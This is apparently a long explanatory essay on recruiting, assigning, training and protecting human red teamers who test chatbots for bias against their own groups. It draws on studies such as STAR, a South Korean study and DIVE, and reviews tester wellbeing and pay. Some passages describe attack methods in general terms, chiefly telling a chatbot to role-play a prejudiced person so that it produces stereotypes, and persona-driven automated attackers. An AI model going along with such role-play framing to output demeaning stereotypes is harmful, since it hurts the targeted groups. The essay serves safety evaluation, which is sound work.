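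Táíwò accepts that an unrepresentative member of a group may well know more about it than the others in the room. Engineers from a caste also face insults aimed at the whole caste, so they are good testers for those insults. They are most likely to miss harms that come from belonging to the group and also being poor, old or far from a city. Táíwò argues from his own life and a few public cases, and doesn't measure how much advantaged members of a group tend to miss.

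His alternative is to build "new rooms", and his example is Flint, Michigan. After the city changed its water supply in April 2014, residents reported discoloured tap water with an alarming smell. State officials insisted that it was safe. The residents found scientists with laboratories, handed out sampling kits to their neighbours, and showed that the official report on lead was false.

A red team could copy the arrangement by paying several people to collect examples from neighbours and relatives, who would never apply to be testers, instead of relying on one well-educated representative. It could hold sessions in a community centre, with a helper to type for people who prefer to speak. This would take longer than an online form, and the helper might tidy up the wording that made a prompt revealing. The approach would be most worthwhile for a product that poor people have to use, such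 as a benefit claims chatbot.

### Differences within a group

Even testers with similar educations may disagree about insults to their own group. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) studied slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed as terms of solidarity. They recruited through the AI researcher networks Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, partly so that participants would have similar schooling and knowledge of the field. Black, LGBTQIA+ and female participants each judged 100 posts containing a slur against their own group.

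Agreement was very low. Krippendorff's alpha, which is read like kappa, was 0.06 for the slur against Black people, 0.15 for the one against gay people and 0.21 for the one against women. Participants agreed only slightly more about whether to report a post as hate speech when they assumed its author belonged to the group (0.18) than when they assumed the author did not (0.15). Interviews with seven participants suggested that personal history explained part of the disagreement.

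Only 21 people completed the task, and reclaimed slurs are an unusually hard case because the same word can be friendly or hateful. Short posts also leave out most of the context needed to tell which is meant. People would presumably agree more about a chatbot that calls Black applicants lazy. Still, an organiser who hires one gay tester and treats his silence as approval is taking a large risk. Hiring several people who differ in age, class and region would be better.

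Recruiting becomes difficult when testers must belong to two or more marginalised groups. Suppose that in a city with a million adults, 5% belong to an oppressed caste and 1% are blind. If caste and blindness are unrelated, only about 500 adults belong to both groups. If half of them are women, a quarter of those women read English well, and one in twenty of those volunteers, the organiser will have about three applicants.

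With three testers, the organiser cannot tell a common view from a personal one. She may also be unable to keep them anonymous, because anyone who knows the community could work out who "the blind Dalit woman on the team" was. Dropping the English requirement would quadruple the number of testers, and recruiting by phone across several cities would raise it further. If there is still only one tester, the organiser can record her findings as leads to follow up, without presenting them as the opinion of blind women from her caste.

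### Twenty testers in South Korea

The study by Kim, Lim and colleagues gives the most detailed account here of people testing AI models for contempt towards their own group. The participants were students and graduates of universities outside Seoul, which Koreans disparage as *jibangdae*. Employers may rate these graduates lower for the same performance, and the prejudice extends to dating and marriage. Many people consider this prejudice fair because university places seem to depend on effort alone.

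The researchers advertised on two online forums, one for professionals and one for students, and 117 people responded. Applicants described their experiences and completed a questionnaire on symptoms of trauma. The researchers excluded seven who reported signs such as disturbed sleep or constant watchfulness, and gave them information about counselling. They selected 20 of the others. Fourteen were women, 18 were under 30 and at least nine were undergraduates, so few of them had faced the prejudice over a long career.

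Each participant then went through the following steps in an online session with the researchers:

1. A 20-minute lesson covered AI bias, the purpose of red teaming, the software and how to judge whether an answer was harmful. The researchers also supplied optional templates for attacks, with examples about unrelated subjects.
2. Participants answered questions about their mood, their self-esteem and how they saw their group.
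3. For 45 minutes, they tried to get a commercial chatbot of their choice to produce harmful stereotypes about regional universities. They recorded each attempt and judged the result themselves.
4. They answered the questions again, took a break with an optional guided meditation, and finished with an interview and a debriefing.

The group made 82 attempts. Participants judged 52 successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 too ambiguous to call.

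Participants based their scenarios on things that had happened to them or that they feared. One had heard from older students that parents in a certain area wanted tutors only from prestigious universities, and built a scenario around such a parent. Others used job interviews, family meals and blind dates. When an answer brought back the unease of a real encounter, some participants asked more about the same point. Walter and Mossner give emotion a similar role, but here it helped people provoke harmful answers as well as recognise them.

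The participants thought that outsiders could not have asked such searching questions. They may be right, but the study cannot show this because it included no outsiders. Graduates of Seoul universities also know the stereotypes, may have heard blunter versions from friends who assumed that nobody present would mind, and might even be better at getting a chatbot to repeat them.

The count of 52 successes should also be read with care, because the participants scored their own work. Their most common method was to tell the chatbot to play a prejudiced person. If it then made prejudiced remarks, it was doing what they asked, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that is a failure. The researchers also noted more worrying cases. In 35, an answer took the inferiority of regional universities for granted, and in 17, the chatbot added a prejudice that the tester had not supplied. These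 categories also rested on the participants' judgements.

The testing upset people. Distress rose with an effect size (Cohen's d) of 1.08, which here means that the average rise was slightly larger than the standard deviation of the individual changes. Negative emotions rose almost as much (1.00), and participants' awareness of stigma rose less (0.71). Collective self-esteem, which covers how people value their group and think others value it, fell (0.47). Individual self-esteem did not change significantly.

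The evidence for the fall in collective self-esteem is weak. The p-value was 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and the result would not be significant after a standard correction for testing six scales. The evidence for the rise in distress is much stronger, but without a control group, the study can't separate the effect of seeing insults to one's own group from the effect of spending 45 minutes drawing out insults of any kind. The researchers did not follow participants up, so how long the effects lasted is also unknown.

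Some participants began to accept what the chatbot said about them. One felt that "the whole world" was speaking, because the model had learned from so many people. Another felt "overpowered by logic" when the chatbot produced statistics. Many were trying to be objective, so they classed answers that relied on facts and figures as safe even though those answers hurt. Some of these answers may have been safe, but a true statistic can still be used in a demeaning argument. Testers who come to believe a stereotype will be worse at recognising it, so their distress harms the testing as well as the testers themselves.

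Five of the 20 participants had reactions serious enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Yet 14 said 45 minutes was too short, and most were willing to take part again. They described pride in a successful attack, relief when the chatbot refused to insult them, and a sense of protecting people like themselves. Organisers should take this willingness seriously but not treat it as proof that the work is harmless.

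### What training can add

According to the achievement thesis, people have to work for a standpoint, and that work takes longer than 20 minutes. The Korean lesson mostly taught participants how to attack a chatbot. It probably helped, since many participants struggled at first and improved quickly after one success, but the researchers did not compare them with untrained testers. Participants said they would have preferred examples about their own situation to the general templates.

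Such examples could also narrow what testers look for. If every tester reads about a snobbish job interviewer, many will write about job interviews. The organiser can avoid this by asking testers for their own ideas before showing them anyone else's. Chance and colleagues gave their participants no training so that it wouldn't influence their judgements.

Another kind of lesson would help testers make sense of what they already know. A small group could spend an afternoon on consciousness-raising before testing begins, though this would not be equivalent to years of political work. The session might also make people less ready to accept a chatbot's claims. Kim, Lim and colleagues recommend teaching testers about the history of the discrimination and why language models can sound authoritative when they are wrong. Their own participants worked alone, which Engelstad would consider a poor way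 to draw on what a group knows.

Whether training can do the same for outsiders is disputed. *Subjective Isms?* (2024), a paper on abusive language, cites Sandra Harding for the view that annotators are largely competent only within their own lived experience, however much training they receive. It reports that in one earlier study white annotators were much worse than Black annotators at identifying anti-Black racism. But that gap does not rule out improvement through training. The attribution to Harding is also doubtful, because she thought outsiders could learn.

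There is some evidence that what people are taught affects what they notice. *On the Intentionality of Cultural Products* reports an experiment on how Black History Month displays from American schools affected people's perception of racism. People perceived more racism after seeing displays from schools where most pupils were Black, which contained more critical history, than after seeing displays from mostly white schools. Those who saw displays from mostly white schools perceived somewhat more racism than those who saw no display. People who perceive more racism may not perceive it more accurately, and a course for testers may not have the same effect as a display. But the result suggests that companies training testers from outside an affected group should ask members of that group to write the lessons.

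### What screening takes away

The seven people whom the Korean researchers excluded may have known things that the other testers did not. Someone who still loses sleep over what an interviewer said could have experienced a harsher form of the prejudice, or thought about it more. A team testing a chatbot for rape survivors would have a much more serious version of this problem, because a strict trauma screen could exclude many of the people with relevant experience.

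Nobody has measured how much knowledge a team loses by excluding the most distressed applicants. What people know need not be proportional to how much they have suffered. Táíwò, writing about his own trauma, says that pain is a poor teacher and that "oppression is not a prep school". He does not deny that people can learn from pain, but he thinks it destroys more often than it builds. On his view, excluding these applicants is no reason to think that a team has lost its best testers.

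The study's distress figures come from people who had passed a strict screening test for trauma symptoms, had a counselling psychologist watching over them and worked for only 45 minutes. An exercise without these precautions would probably upset people more.

People excluded from the attacks because they are at risk could still suggest situations to test, comment on the plan or explain in an interview why a certain phrase hurts, without having to read new insults from a chatbot. They should be free to refuse this as well, since recalling the experience can be painful. An organiser who screens applicants has to keep their answers confidential, especially if some applicants already work for the company.

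### Safeguards from other professions

Few researchers have studied the mental health of red teamers. For *AURA* (2024), Zhang, Amores and colleagues surveyed 67 people who moderate, label or test harmful content, and interviewed 22. Only nine of those surveyed and seven of those interviewed did red teaming. Some described guilt about setting out to produce unpleasant material, in addition to the effects of seeing it. Doing the work well could make them feel worse about themselves.

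*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) calls this "interactional labour", because testers have to take part in a harmful exchange and not just look at it. Knowing that the other party is a machine may not protect them enough. The paper cites a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which people gave electric shocks to a learner they knew was not real. Participants showed physical signs of stress even when the learner communicated only by text, though less than when they could see and hear her.

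Pendse and colleagues looked for safeguards in professions with similar demands:

| Profession | What people in it do | How a red team could adapt it |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | "De-role" after playing a disturbing character, by marking where the part ends and they begin, then talk about it with colleagues | Use a separate account for attacks and hold a debriefing afterwards |
| Social workers | Keep a varied caseload | Move testers between different harms |
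| Conflict photographers | Learn their own warning signs and limit their exposure, as people do with radiation | Agree beforehand on when to stop |
| Content moderators | Turn off sound, shrink images and talk to colleagues | Offer similar controls and pay experienced testers to support new ones |

These ideas are sensible, but Pendse and colleagues argue by analogy and did not test them on red teamers. The analogy with actors is also weaker for in-group testers, because a tester who stops playing a bigot still belongs to the group the bigot was talking about.

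Varied work matters more to testers from marginalised communities than to their colleagues. A worker in Zhang and colleagues' study did not want a team made up entirely of white men, but warned that repeatedly seeing insults to one's own group can have a long-term effect. An organiser who assigns Black testers only anti-Black racism will make the most of their knowledge but also expose them to the most harm. The organiser could instead assign them such attacks only where their knowledge is likely to make a difference, and give them other work the rest of the time.

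Waseem suggests another way to reduce exposure. Crowdworkers review the material first, and the experts see mainly the cases on which the crowdworkers disagree. This would spare the experts much obvious abuse, but it would also hide any subtle insult that every crowdworker mistook for a compliment. In-group testers would therefore still need to see a sample of the answers that everyone else had passed.

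Shorter sessions are probably worthwhile too. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, people who worked with harmful content for longer stretches each day reported worse sleep (a correlation of 0.43). This doesn't prove that the work caused it, and most respondents were moderators. One worker said that becoming hardened to the material can impair a person's judgement, so long exposure may eventually make a tester less able to recognise harm.

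Offering testers a therapist is not enough. Pendse and colleagues report that content moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed, but those who used mental health services were not significantly less so. People in greater distress may be more likely to seek help, so this does not show that therapy fails. Some moderators did not want to burden a counsellor with what they had seen, and many feared that the counsellor would report to their employer. Support for testers should be confidential and separate from the company.

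*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) criticises the claim that public red-teaming events were safe because nobody used the therapists on call. Participants may have felt ashamed, or the distress may have come later.

### Fair pay and the charge of extraction

Kim, Lim and colleagues paid participants $38 for a session of 120 to 150 minutes, or about $15 to $19 an hour, and guaranteed the full amount to anyone who stopped early. The guarantee is as important as the rate, because a tester who earns money only for successful attacks has a reason to keep going when upset and to exaggerate how harmful an answer is.

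According to Gillespie and colleagues, AI companies have rewarded some outside experts with prestige, job opportunities or free access to their models instead of money. Contractors often lack the health benefits that employees have. Pendse and colleagues mention a content moderator who had to ask full-time coworkers for money to see her psychiatrist. A company that relies on contractors for diversity should budget for their care and keep paying for it for some time after the contract ends.

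A company may rely on its few Black or disabled employees to test for harms to their groups, on top of the jobs it hired them to do. Gillespie and colleagues note that employees may struggle to refuse and may be unable to speak publicly about what they find. An organiser should ask for volunteers through someone who has no say over the employees' promotion, and count the testing as working hours.

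Community organisations also need to be paid, because finding and supporting testers takes their staff's time. *Envisioning Communities* (2021) recommends compensation to keep participation from becoming extractive, where the company takes something valuable from a community and gives little back.

Some critics think a fee alone does not answer this charge. Dalal, Hall and Johnson (2024), in *Provocation*, imagine Thuy, a Vietnamese activist who labels photographs of cultural objects so that a company can improve its image generator. The company pays her once, then charges for the improved product, so her community has to buy back the results of her work. Publishers who can now generate accurate pictures of Vietnamese culture may stop paying Vietnamese people for advice. More accurate images can also help those who want to impersonate or abuse Vietnamese people.

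Thuy's case is invented, although it draws on the researchers' experience, and it is not evidence of how often any of this happens. A one-off fee can also be fair. For example, a security consultant who finds a flaw in a bank's software does not expect a stake in the bank. Thuy's position differs because much of what she sells is common knowledge in her community, whose other members receive nothing and never agreed to the deal. In red teaming, those members may benefit from a chatbot that insults them less, but only if they can use it and the company fixes what the testers found.

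The company can therefore promise some things before anyone starts: who will own the prompts, whether testers may publish them, and when it will report back on what it has fixed. Pendse and colleagues recommend such reports for the testers' sake too, because content moderators felt better about their work when they learned it had made a difference. If the company cannot promise to act on the findings, it should say so while people can still turn the work down.

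## Assigning testers to attack or to judge

A Deaf tester could try to make a chatbot insult Deaf people, or she could read the answers other testers got from it and mark the insulting ones. Demographic matching, which means assigning attacks or ratings about a group to members of that group, might help with only one of these jobs.

Researchers who use matching often use it for judging. For *ALTO* (2026), a collection of online abuse against women in Africa and the Levant, two women labelled the material in each language, and an expert settled their disagreements. *ALTO* had no male annotators for comparison, so it can't show whether matching made a difference. One experiment compared matched and unmatched testers, both as attackers and as judges.

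### How STAR tested both jobs

Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google ran *STAR* in January 2024. They collected 8,360 conversations in which people tried to make a chatbot break its safety rules. The latest version of the paper reports 313 participants, all living in the United States. Of these, 225 attacked the chatbot and 286 judged conversations, so about 200 did both. An earlier version reported 227 attackers and 308 judges.

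Each conversation went through up to four steps:

1. Software gave the attacker a rule to break, a level of aggression and a situation to imitate, such as looking for information. If the rule concerned hate speech or discriminatory stereotypes, the software also named a target by race, gender or both, for example Asian women.
2. The attacker picked a topic and talked to the chatbot, for about 16 turns on average, then recorded whether it had broken the assigned rule or any other.
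3. Two annotators read the conversation separately. They rated it on a four-point scale from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't", and explained their ratings.
4. If the two ratings were at least two points apart, a third person, the arbitrator, read the conversation and both explanations, then added a rating and reasons. The researchers kept all three ratings.

Half of the attacks on each group came from in-group testers and half from out-group testers. Annotators and arbitrators normally belonged to the targeted group, but the researchers gave some conversations to out-group members for comparison. In-group annotators alone judged 59% of the conversations about hate speech and stereotypes, out-group annotators alone judged 24%, and both kinds of annotator judged 17%. For rules about medicine and public debate, the annotators were medical professionals and fact-checkers.

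The researchers could not recruit as many non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men as they wanted. Only about 2% of the participants were non-binary and 7% Asian, while 55% were white. So even a large company can run short of testers when it matches them on just two characteristics.

The instructions strongly affected what people attacked. The researchers sorted samples of nearly 4,000 conversations from several exercises by theme. Two themes, gender and race bias and racism, made up 42% of the STAR sample but only 6% of the sample from Anthropic's early exercise, where testers chose their own targets. The exercises differed in other ways too, but organisers can probably get more attacks on a particular harm just by asking for them, whoever the attackers are.

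### Attackers from inside and outside the group

In-group attackers got the chatbot to break some rule in 41% of conversations, compared with 35% for out-group attackers (p = 0.10). In-group attackers got it to break the specific rule they were assigned in 26% of conversations, compared with 29% for out-group attackers (p = 0.30). Neither difference is statistically significant.

The two groups may still differ in how good they are at attacking. A p-value of 0.10 means that if they were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. Approximate 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the p-values, give the ranges of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. In-group attackers could be anywhere from 1 percentage point worse to 13 points better for any rule, and from 9 points worse to 3 points better for the assigned rule.

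An advantage of 13 points would be worth having. To show that any difference was too small to matter, the researchers would first have had to set a limit for "too small". With a limit of 3 points either way, they would have needed about 2,000 attacks from each group, even if the two success rates came out identical.

It is also somewhat unclear what the success rates measure. Annotators rated only whether the chatbot broke the assigned rule, and attackers recorded whether it broke any others, so the comparison of how often it broke any rule at all probably relies on the attackers' own judgments. If in-group attackers are quicker to see an answer as an insult, they would report more successes without provoking more insults.

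The design also kept testers from using one likely advantage, knowledge of harms that the safety policy had overlooked, because attackers could choose a topic but not the rule or the group. Two groups with equal success rates may also find different failures. For example, outsiders might mostly elicit familiar slurs while in-group attackers find insults that only their own community would know.

Nobody appears to have since published a replication of the attacker comparison. The South Korean study by Kim, Lim and colleagues had no out-group attackers. For now, the case for matching attackers rests on plausible arguments and one inconclusive result.

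### Judges from inside and outside the group

Matching made a clearer difference to judging. In-group annotators said that the chatbot had broken the hate-speech rule in 50% of conversations, compared with 40% or 41% for out-group annotators (the paper's tables differ), a statistically significant gap. For stereotypes, the rates were 44% and 41%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

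The main text of *STAR* gives combined rates of 45% for in-group annotators and 30% for out-group annotators, in both the early and the latest version. The 30% is almost certainly a mistake. The tables put the out-group rate at 38 or 39%, which would make the gap six or seven points instead of fifteen. Even those figures are puzzling, because a combined rate should fall between the rates for the two rules, and both of those are at least 40%.

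The nine-point and three-point gaps are both uncertain enough that they could easily reflect the same underlying difference, so they don't show that in-group knowledge matters for hate speech but not for stereotypes.

The annotators' explanations suggest that the two groups noticed different things. In-group annotators more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Out-group annotators were more likely to excuse a conversation because the chatbot had included a disclaimer, but they also seemed more likely to object when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's offensive remark. If the explanations are representative, replacing all the out-group annotators with in-group ones would have added some objections and lost others.

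Part of the gap may come from the instructions, where annotators read that members of a group are best placed to assess harm to it. The instructions also listed the groups from whose perspective each annotator was well suited to judge. Reading this may have made annotators more confident about calling an answer harmful, or made them feel that the researchers expected it.

### What the arbitrators did

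Arbitrators rarely sided entirely with one annotator. In one conversation, the user brought up racism by white women, and the chatbot's answer included a reminder that not all white women are racist. The arbitrator agreed with an annotator that the chatbot would have done better not to single out white women, but decided that the chatbot had not broken the rule because it was acknowledging the user's experience and rejecting the stereotype.

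The researchers also learned from the explanations where their rules were unclear. Some annotators thought a story about discrimination promoted stereotypes, while others thought it taught readers to resist them. Annotators also disagreed about whether to blame a chatbot that an attacker had tricked. Adding more annotators from the targeted group would not settle disputes like these, because the annotators are applying different definitions. The organiser needs to make the rule clearer.

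The paper describes the arbitrators' reasoning as thoughtful but does not test whether arbitration led to more accurate verdicts. The rule for triggering arbitration also misses some disagreements about the verdict. If one annotator chooses "probably broke the rule" and another chooses "probably didn't", their ratings are only one point apart, so no arbitrator sees the conversation. Subtle insults are likely to produce this kind of hesitant disagreement. An organiser copying the method should also send a conversation to arbitration whenever the two annotators disagree about whether the rule was broken.

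### Whether flagging more means detecting more

In-group annotators flagged more hate speech, which could mean that they recognise harm better or just that they object more readily. Researchers can distinguish between these explanations using signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty.

Suppose a company has 1,000 chatbot outputs, of which 200 are harmful. In-group judges flag 80% of the harmful ones (their hit rate) and 20% of the harmless ones (their false-alarm rate). Out-group judges are more cautious and flag 60% of the harmful ones and 8% of the harmless ones. A third set of judges combines the higher hit rate with the lower false-alarm rate.

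| Judges | Harmful outputs flagged (of 200) | Harmless outputs flagged (of 800) | Total flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-group | 160 | 160 | 320 | 1.68 |
| Out-group | 120 | 64 | 184 | 1.66 |
| Third set | 160 | 64 | 224 | 2.25 |

The last column measures how well the judges tell harmful outputs from harmless ones. The theory assumes that each output gives a judge some impression of how bad it is. Harmful outputs tend to give stronger impressions, but the two kinds overlap, and the judge flags everything above some threshold. If the impressions for each kind follow a bell curve of the same width, d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. The formula is

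d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For the in-group judges, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.20) is −0.84, so d′ is 1.68. For the out-group judges, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.08) is −1.41, which gives 1.66.

The in-group judges flag 136 more outputs because they have a lower threshold, but they are hardly any better at telling harmful outputs from harmless ones. If the out-group judges lowered their threshold until they also caught 160 harmful outputs, they would flag about 166 harmless ones, nearly the same as the in-group judges. The company could get that result by telling its existing staff to flag anything doubtful. That instruction could not reproduce the third set of judges' results.

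In the example, a lower threshold catches 40 more harmful outputs but raises 96 more false alarms. It may still be useful if someone checks each flag before the company changes anything. But it is a bad choice if the company automatically blocks whatever the judges flag, since that might block harmless answers about the group the company wants to protect.

STAR's flag rates could mean that some testers were better at telling harmful content from harmless content, or that they had a lower threshold for flagging, because the researchers had no independent list of which conversations were harmful. In one of the two studies of ableist comments, disabled raters scored only the ableist comments higher than non-disabled raters did, which looks like a better ability to tell the two apart. In the other, disabled people in India scored both ableist and non-ableist comments higher than disabled Americans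 did, which looks more like a lower threshold.

Annotators' beliefs can matter as well as their identities. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews a 2022 study in which people who held more racist beliefs tended to see less toxicity in anti-Black language and more in African American English. If African American English is not toxic in itself, these people had fewer hits and more false alarms. A different threshold could not explain this, because it would raise or lower both. The paper also reviews a 2019 study in which annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they were told its likely dialect. Giving judges context can therefore reduce some false alarms.

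### Psychological tests with an outside standard

Testing whether targets of prejudice are better at detecting it requires a standard that does not depend on the judges, and psychologists have sometimes found one. In 2005 Jennifer Richeson and Nicole Shelton showed Black and white judges short silent clips of white people in conversation, whose racial bias they had measured separately. The Black judges' impressions matched those measurements better than the white judges' did.

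That is evidence of greater accuracy, not just a lower threshold. But the judges were watching facial expressions and gestures, and a chatbot transcript has neither. The skill may carry over to tone and word choice, or it may mostly be limited to reading faces and gestures.

Jessica Nelson, Glenn Adams and Phia Salter used signal detection in a 2013 study of Black and white American students. They mixed true statements about past racism with invented ones and asked students which were true. The Black students were better at telling the true statements from the invented ones, and this difference in knowledge helped explain why they also perceived more racism in the present.

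Both results support the view that members of targeted groups tend to know more, but education may explain much of the second. The Black students attended historically Black universities, while the white students attended a university in the Midwest, so the two groups may have learned different history. The result fits the claim that people acquire a standpoint through study at least as well as it fits the claim that they acquire it through daily experience. The study also tested knowledge of history, which is a different task from spotting an insult in a new sentence.

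### When a group's reaction is part of the harm

Some harms are defined partly by how people react to them. For example, whether a joke about sign language demeans Deaf people depends partly on how Deaf people take it. If most of them find it demeaning after thinking it over, a hearing judge who calls it harmless is probably wrong.

Suppose instead that the chatbot tells the parents of a deaf child that signing will stop the child from learning to speak. Whether this is bad advice depends on how children acquire language. Deaf adults may have very good evidence about that, so their objection is a strong reason to investigate, but research on children could in principle show that they were mistaken. Their reaction is evidence of the harm but does not help to define it.

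The distinction affects what counts as a false alarm. If in-group judges flag many more jokes than outsiders do, the extra flags may be correct because the jokes hurt in a way that outsiders cannot feel. When the extra flags are on medical advice, someone can check the advice itself. Dror's exception for claims about what hurts matters most in practice in deciding which flags are false alarms.

Even when people's reactions help to define a harm, a single judge can be wrong about it. A Deaf tester who loves a joke that most Deaf people hate has misjudged how demeaning it is. A whole group can also become so used to contempt that its members stop noticing it. It is therefore better to rely on the reactions many people have after reflection, though even those are not conclusive.

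In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) asked 637 raters two questions about pairs of prompts and images: "How harmful do you find this?" and "How harmful would others find this?" They drew the 1,000 pairs in their dataset, DIVE, from the Adversarial Nibbler contest, favouring pairs on which earlier judges had disagreed. The raters were spread evenly across 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, and each rated about 50 pairs on a five-point scale.

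Groups differed more on personal harm than on harm to others. The probability that a randomly chosen Black rater gave a higher score than a randomly chosen white rater was 0.57 for personal harm and 0.53 for harm to others, where 0.50 would mean no difference. The probability that a woman gave a higher score than a man was 0.55 for personal harm and 0.52 for harm to others.

The average scores in the same study, *Just a Strange Pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025), show this more plainly. Black raters gave an average of 1.09 out of 4 for harm to themselves, and white raters gave 0.70. For harm to others, the averages were 1.23 and 1.04, a gap about half as large. White raters seem to have expected other people to mind images that did not bother them personally.

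An organiser who has to use out-group judges should therefore ask them how the targeted group would react, not only what they think themselves. It is unclear whether they can answer accurately. DIVE's raters had to imagine unspecified "others", and some may have been thinking of children or of people in general.

### Whether the sensitivity is specific

If Toole is right that each kind of oppression forms its own habits of attention, women should differ from men mainly on images about gender. *Just a Strange Pic* tested something close to this, using the difference between each person's scores for harm to others and harm to self. That difference was 0.155 points smaller for women than for men, and still 0.140 points smaller after the researchers removed the 350 pairs about sex or gender. The gap between white raters and everyone else also remained when they removed the 200 pairs about race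 or nationality, going from 0.071 to 0.074.

This suggests that the groups differ in their general sensitivity to unpleasant images, which would be a difference in threshold and a weak reason for matching. The test is not decisive, because it combined Black, Latino and Asian raters into one group, relied on broad topic labels, and averaged over very different images. A special ability to notice a few insults aimed at one's own group could easily disappear in such an average.

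Rastogi, Teh and colleagues also simulated a company using panels of five raters. All-Black, all-Latino and all-South Asian panels each flagged between 24 and 28 of the 450 pairs about bias that a panel drawn from everyone else would probably have passed. That is about 5 or 6% of a set chosen for being disputed, so the share among ordinary outputs would probably be smaller.

Trained staff and automatic filters passed far more. A majority of the policy raters, who were trained in safety guidelines, and two automatic filters all called the same 307 bias pairs safe. DIVE's raters judged many of these harmful. But the study treated the DIVE raters' verdicts as correct when it counted misses, and took the higher of each person's two scores, which favours finding harm. It also had no demographic information about the policy raters, so they might have passed the images because of their backgrounds,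 because they followed narrower rules, or both.

### Why a group average is a poor guide to one tester

Even a reliable difference between groups can be almost useless for predicting one person's judgement. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets in which many people had judged the same material. In one of them, DICES, people rated the safety of chatbot conversations. When raters disagreed about a conversation, no single demographic trait explained more than 1.7% of the variation in their ratings. The highest figure in any of the three datasets was 6.2%.

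Two people from the same demographic group were also barely more likely to agree than two people from different groups. The largest difference was 3.1 percentage points, and overall agreement was between 63 and 71%.

This is compatible with STAR's result. If half the judges come from the targeted group and flag 50% of conversations, while the other half flag 41%, group membership accounts for less than 1% of the variation in verdicts. The rest comes from differences between conversations and between individual judges.

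Group differences become easier to see when many people's ratings are combined. Wang, Zhang and colleagues explain this by splitting each rating into three parts: how people in general see the item, how the rater's demographic background shifts that view, and how the individual rater differs from others with that background. Averaging the ratings of n people with the same background divides the variance of the individual part by n, if individual differences are independent, but leaves the demographic part unchanged.

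Suppose 60% of a group's members and 40% of outsiders would call an answer demeaning. A single in-group judge would pass it 40% of the time. If 21 in-group judges voted, a majority would flag it 83% of the time, compared with 17% for a panel of 21 outsiders. Matching judges to the group therefore works much better with several judges than with one.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained language models to predict individual ratings in five datasets with 2,614 raters in total, including part of DICES. Giving the models a new rater's age, gender, race and education barely improved their predictions. When a rater's earlier judgements were in the training data, identifying the rater helped much more. This is another reason to choose judges by a trial task instead of a demographic form.

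These studies probably understate what matching can do, because much of their material had nothing to do with the raters' identities. Rating the politeness of an office email, for example, reveals little about what a Black rater knows about racism. Orlikowski and colleagues note that other researchers have found stronger effects when the content concerns the rater's own group. Their data also came entirely from the United States and did not cover disability.

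### Whether lived experience needs prompting

For an experiment in *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) wrote 30 posts about immigration, religion or gender that contained no slurs and could pass for ordinary opinion. They designed the posts so that people with relevant experience would plausibly read them differently from others. Half of the 104 participants had such experience, for example because they had migrated.

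Those with the experience found the posts more relevant to their own lives but did not rate them as significantly more harmful (p = 0.61). With only 52 people in each half, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

Before rating any posts, 60 of the participants read about a public dispute, such as an argument over housing for migrants, and talked with an AI interviewer about their own lives. Software turned each conversation into a short first-person account, which the participant could consult while rating. These 60 participants gave the posts an average harm rating of 3.12 out of 5, compared with 2.78 for everyone else. The difference was somewhat larger among people whom the researchers had not chosen for relevant experience.

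Perhaps people do not use what they know unless something prompts them to, and a form asking only for a rating discourages them from trying. The raters may also have guessed that the researchers wanted them to find harm. Agreement between raters fell after the interviews, from an alpha of 0.11 to 0.07, which is some evidence that they were not all giving the expected answer. Some raters also used their own background to explain why a post was harmless.

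There were no correct answers to compare the ratings with, so the higher scores are not evidence of better detection. Still, an organiser could easily ask judges to write a few lines about their own encounters with a harm before they start. She should give in-group and out-group judges the same exercise, or she will not know whether a difference between them comes from their experience or from the exercise.

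### Models that answer as members of a group

In-group judges are expensive and sometimes hard to find, so a red team might instead prompt a language model to judge as, for example, a Black woman. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested such prompts on 23 open-weight models and compared their ratings of how polite, intimate or offensive texts were with ratings from real people.

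With no identity in the prompt, the models' ratings were closest to those of white, college-educated raters. Adding an identity moved the models' ratings closer to those of majority groups but further from those of minority groups. This effect was strongest for offensiveness, where combining two characteristics in the prompt made it worse. A company that used these prompts to learn what offends minority groups could get worse information than if it had left the identity out.

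The researchers compared the full distribution of ratings, not just the average, which matters for a red team. For example, four women rated a comment attacking laws about what women can do with their bodies. Two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one found it very offensive. A large Llama model told to answer as a woman gave an 84% probability to "not offensive at all" and almost none to the top two ratings. The model's output showed near agreement where the women were split, so a company relying on it would have missed the objection of the woman who found the comment very offensive.

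DIVE's results were a little more encouraging. Adding age, gender and ethnicity to the prompt raised a small model's correlation with people's ratings from 0.02 to 0.23, which is still weak. The increase was similar for every ethnic group. Both studies used models well behind the best now available, although Occhipinti and colleagues found that the larger models in their set had the same problem.

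A model may be more useful when told which harm to look for than when told to adopt a persona. GPT-4o was asked to find ableism, and disabled readers accepted its notes on ableist language as often as notes from disabled people. A model prompted this way could read everything once and pass the doubtful cases to human judges.

Simulated identities are less risky for attacking than for judging. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) gave an automated attacker personas such as a political strategist and a stay-at-home mother, which made its prompts more varied and more successful. Some personas were stereotypical, and *PersonaTeaming* stresses that they fall far short of real people's experience. But an unrealistic attacker mostly wastes computing time, because someone still looks at what the chatbot produced, whereas an unrealistic judge can cause a harmful answer to be left out of the results.

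Consulting people also serves a purpose that accurately predicting their views would not. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that a government cannot meet its duty to consult a community by asking a model what the community would say, though it might use the model to anticipate objections. Likewise, a company that tells the public it has consulted disabled people cannot substitute a model's answers for theirs.

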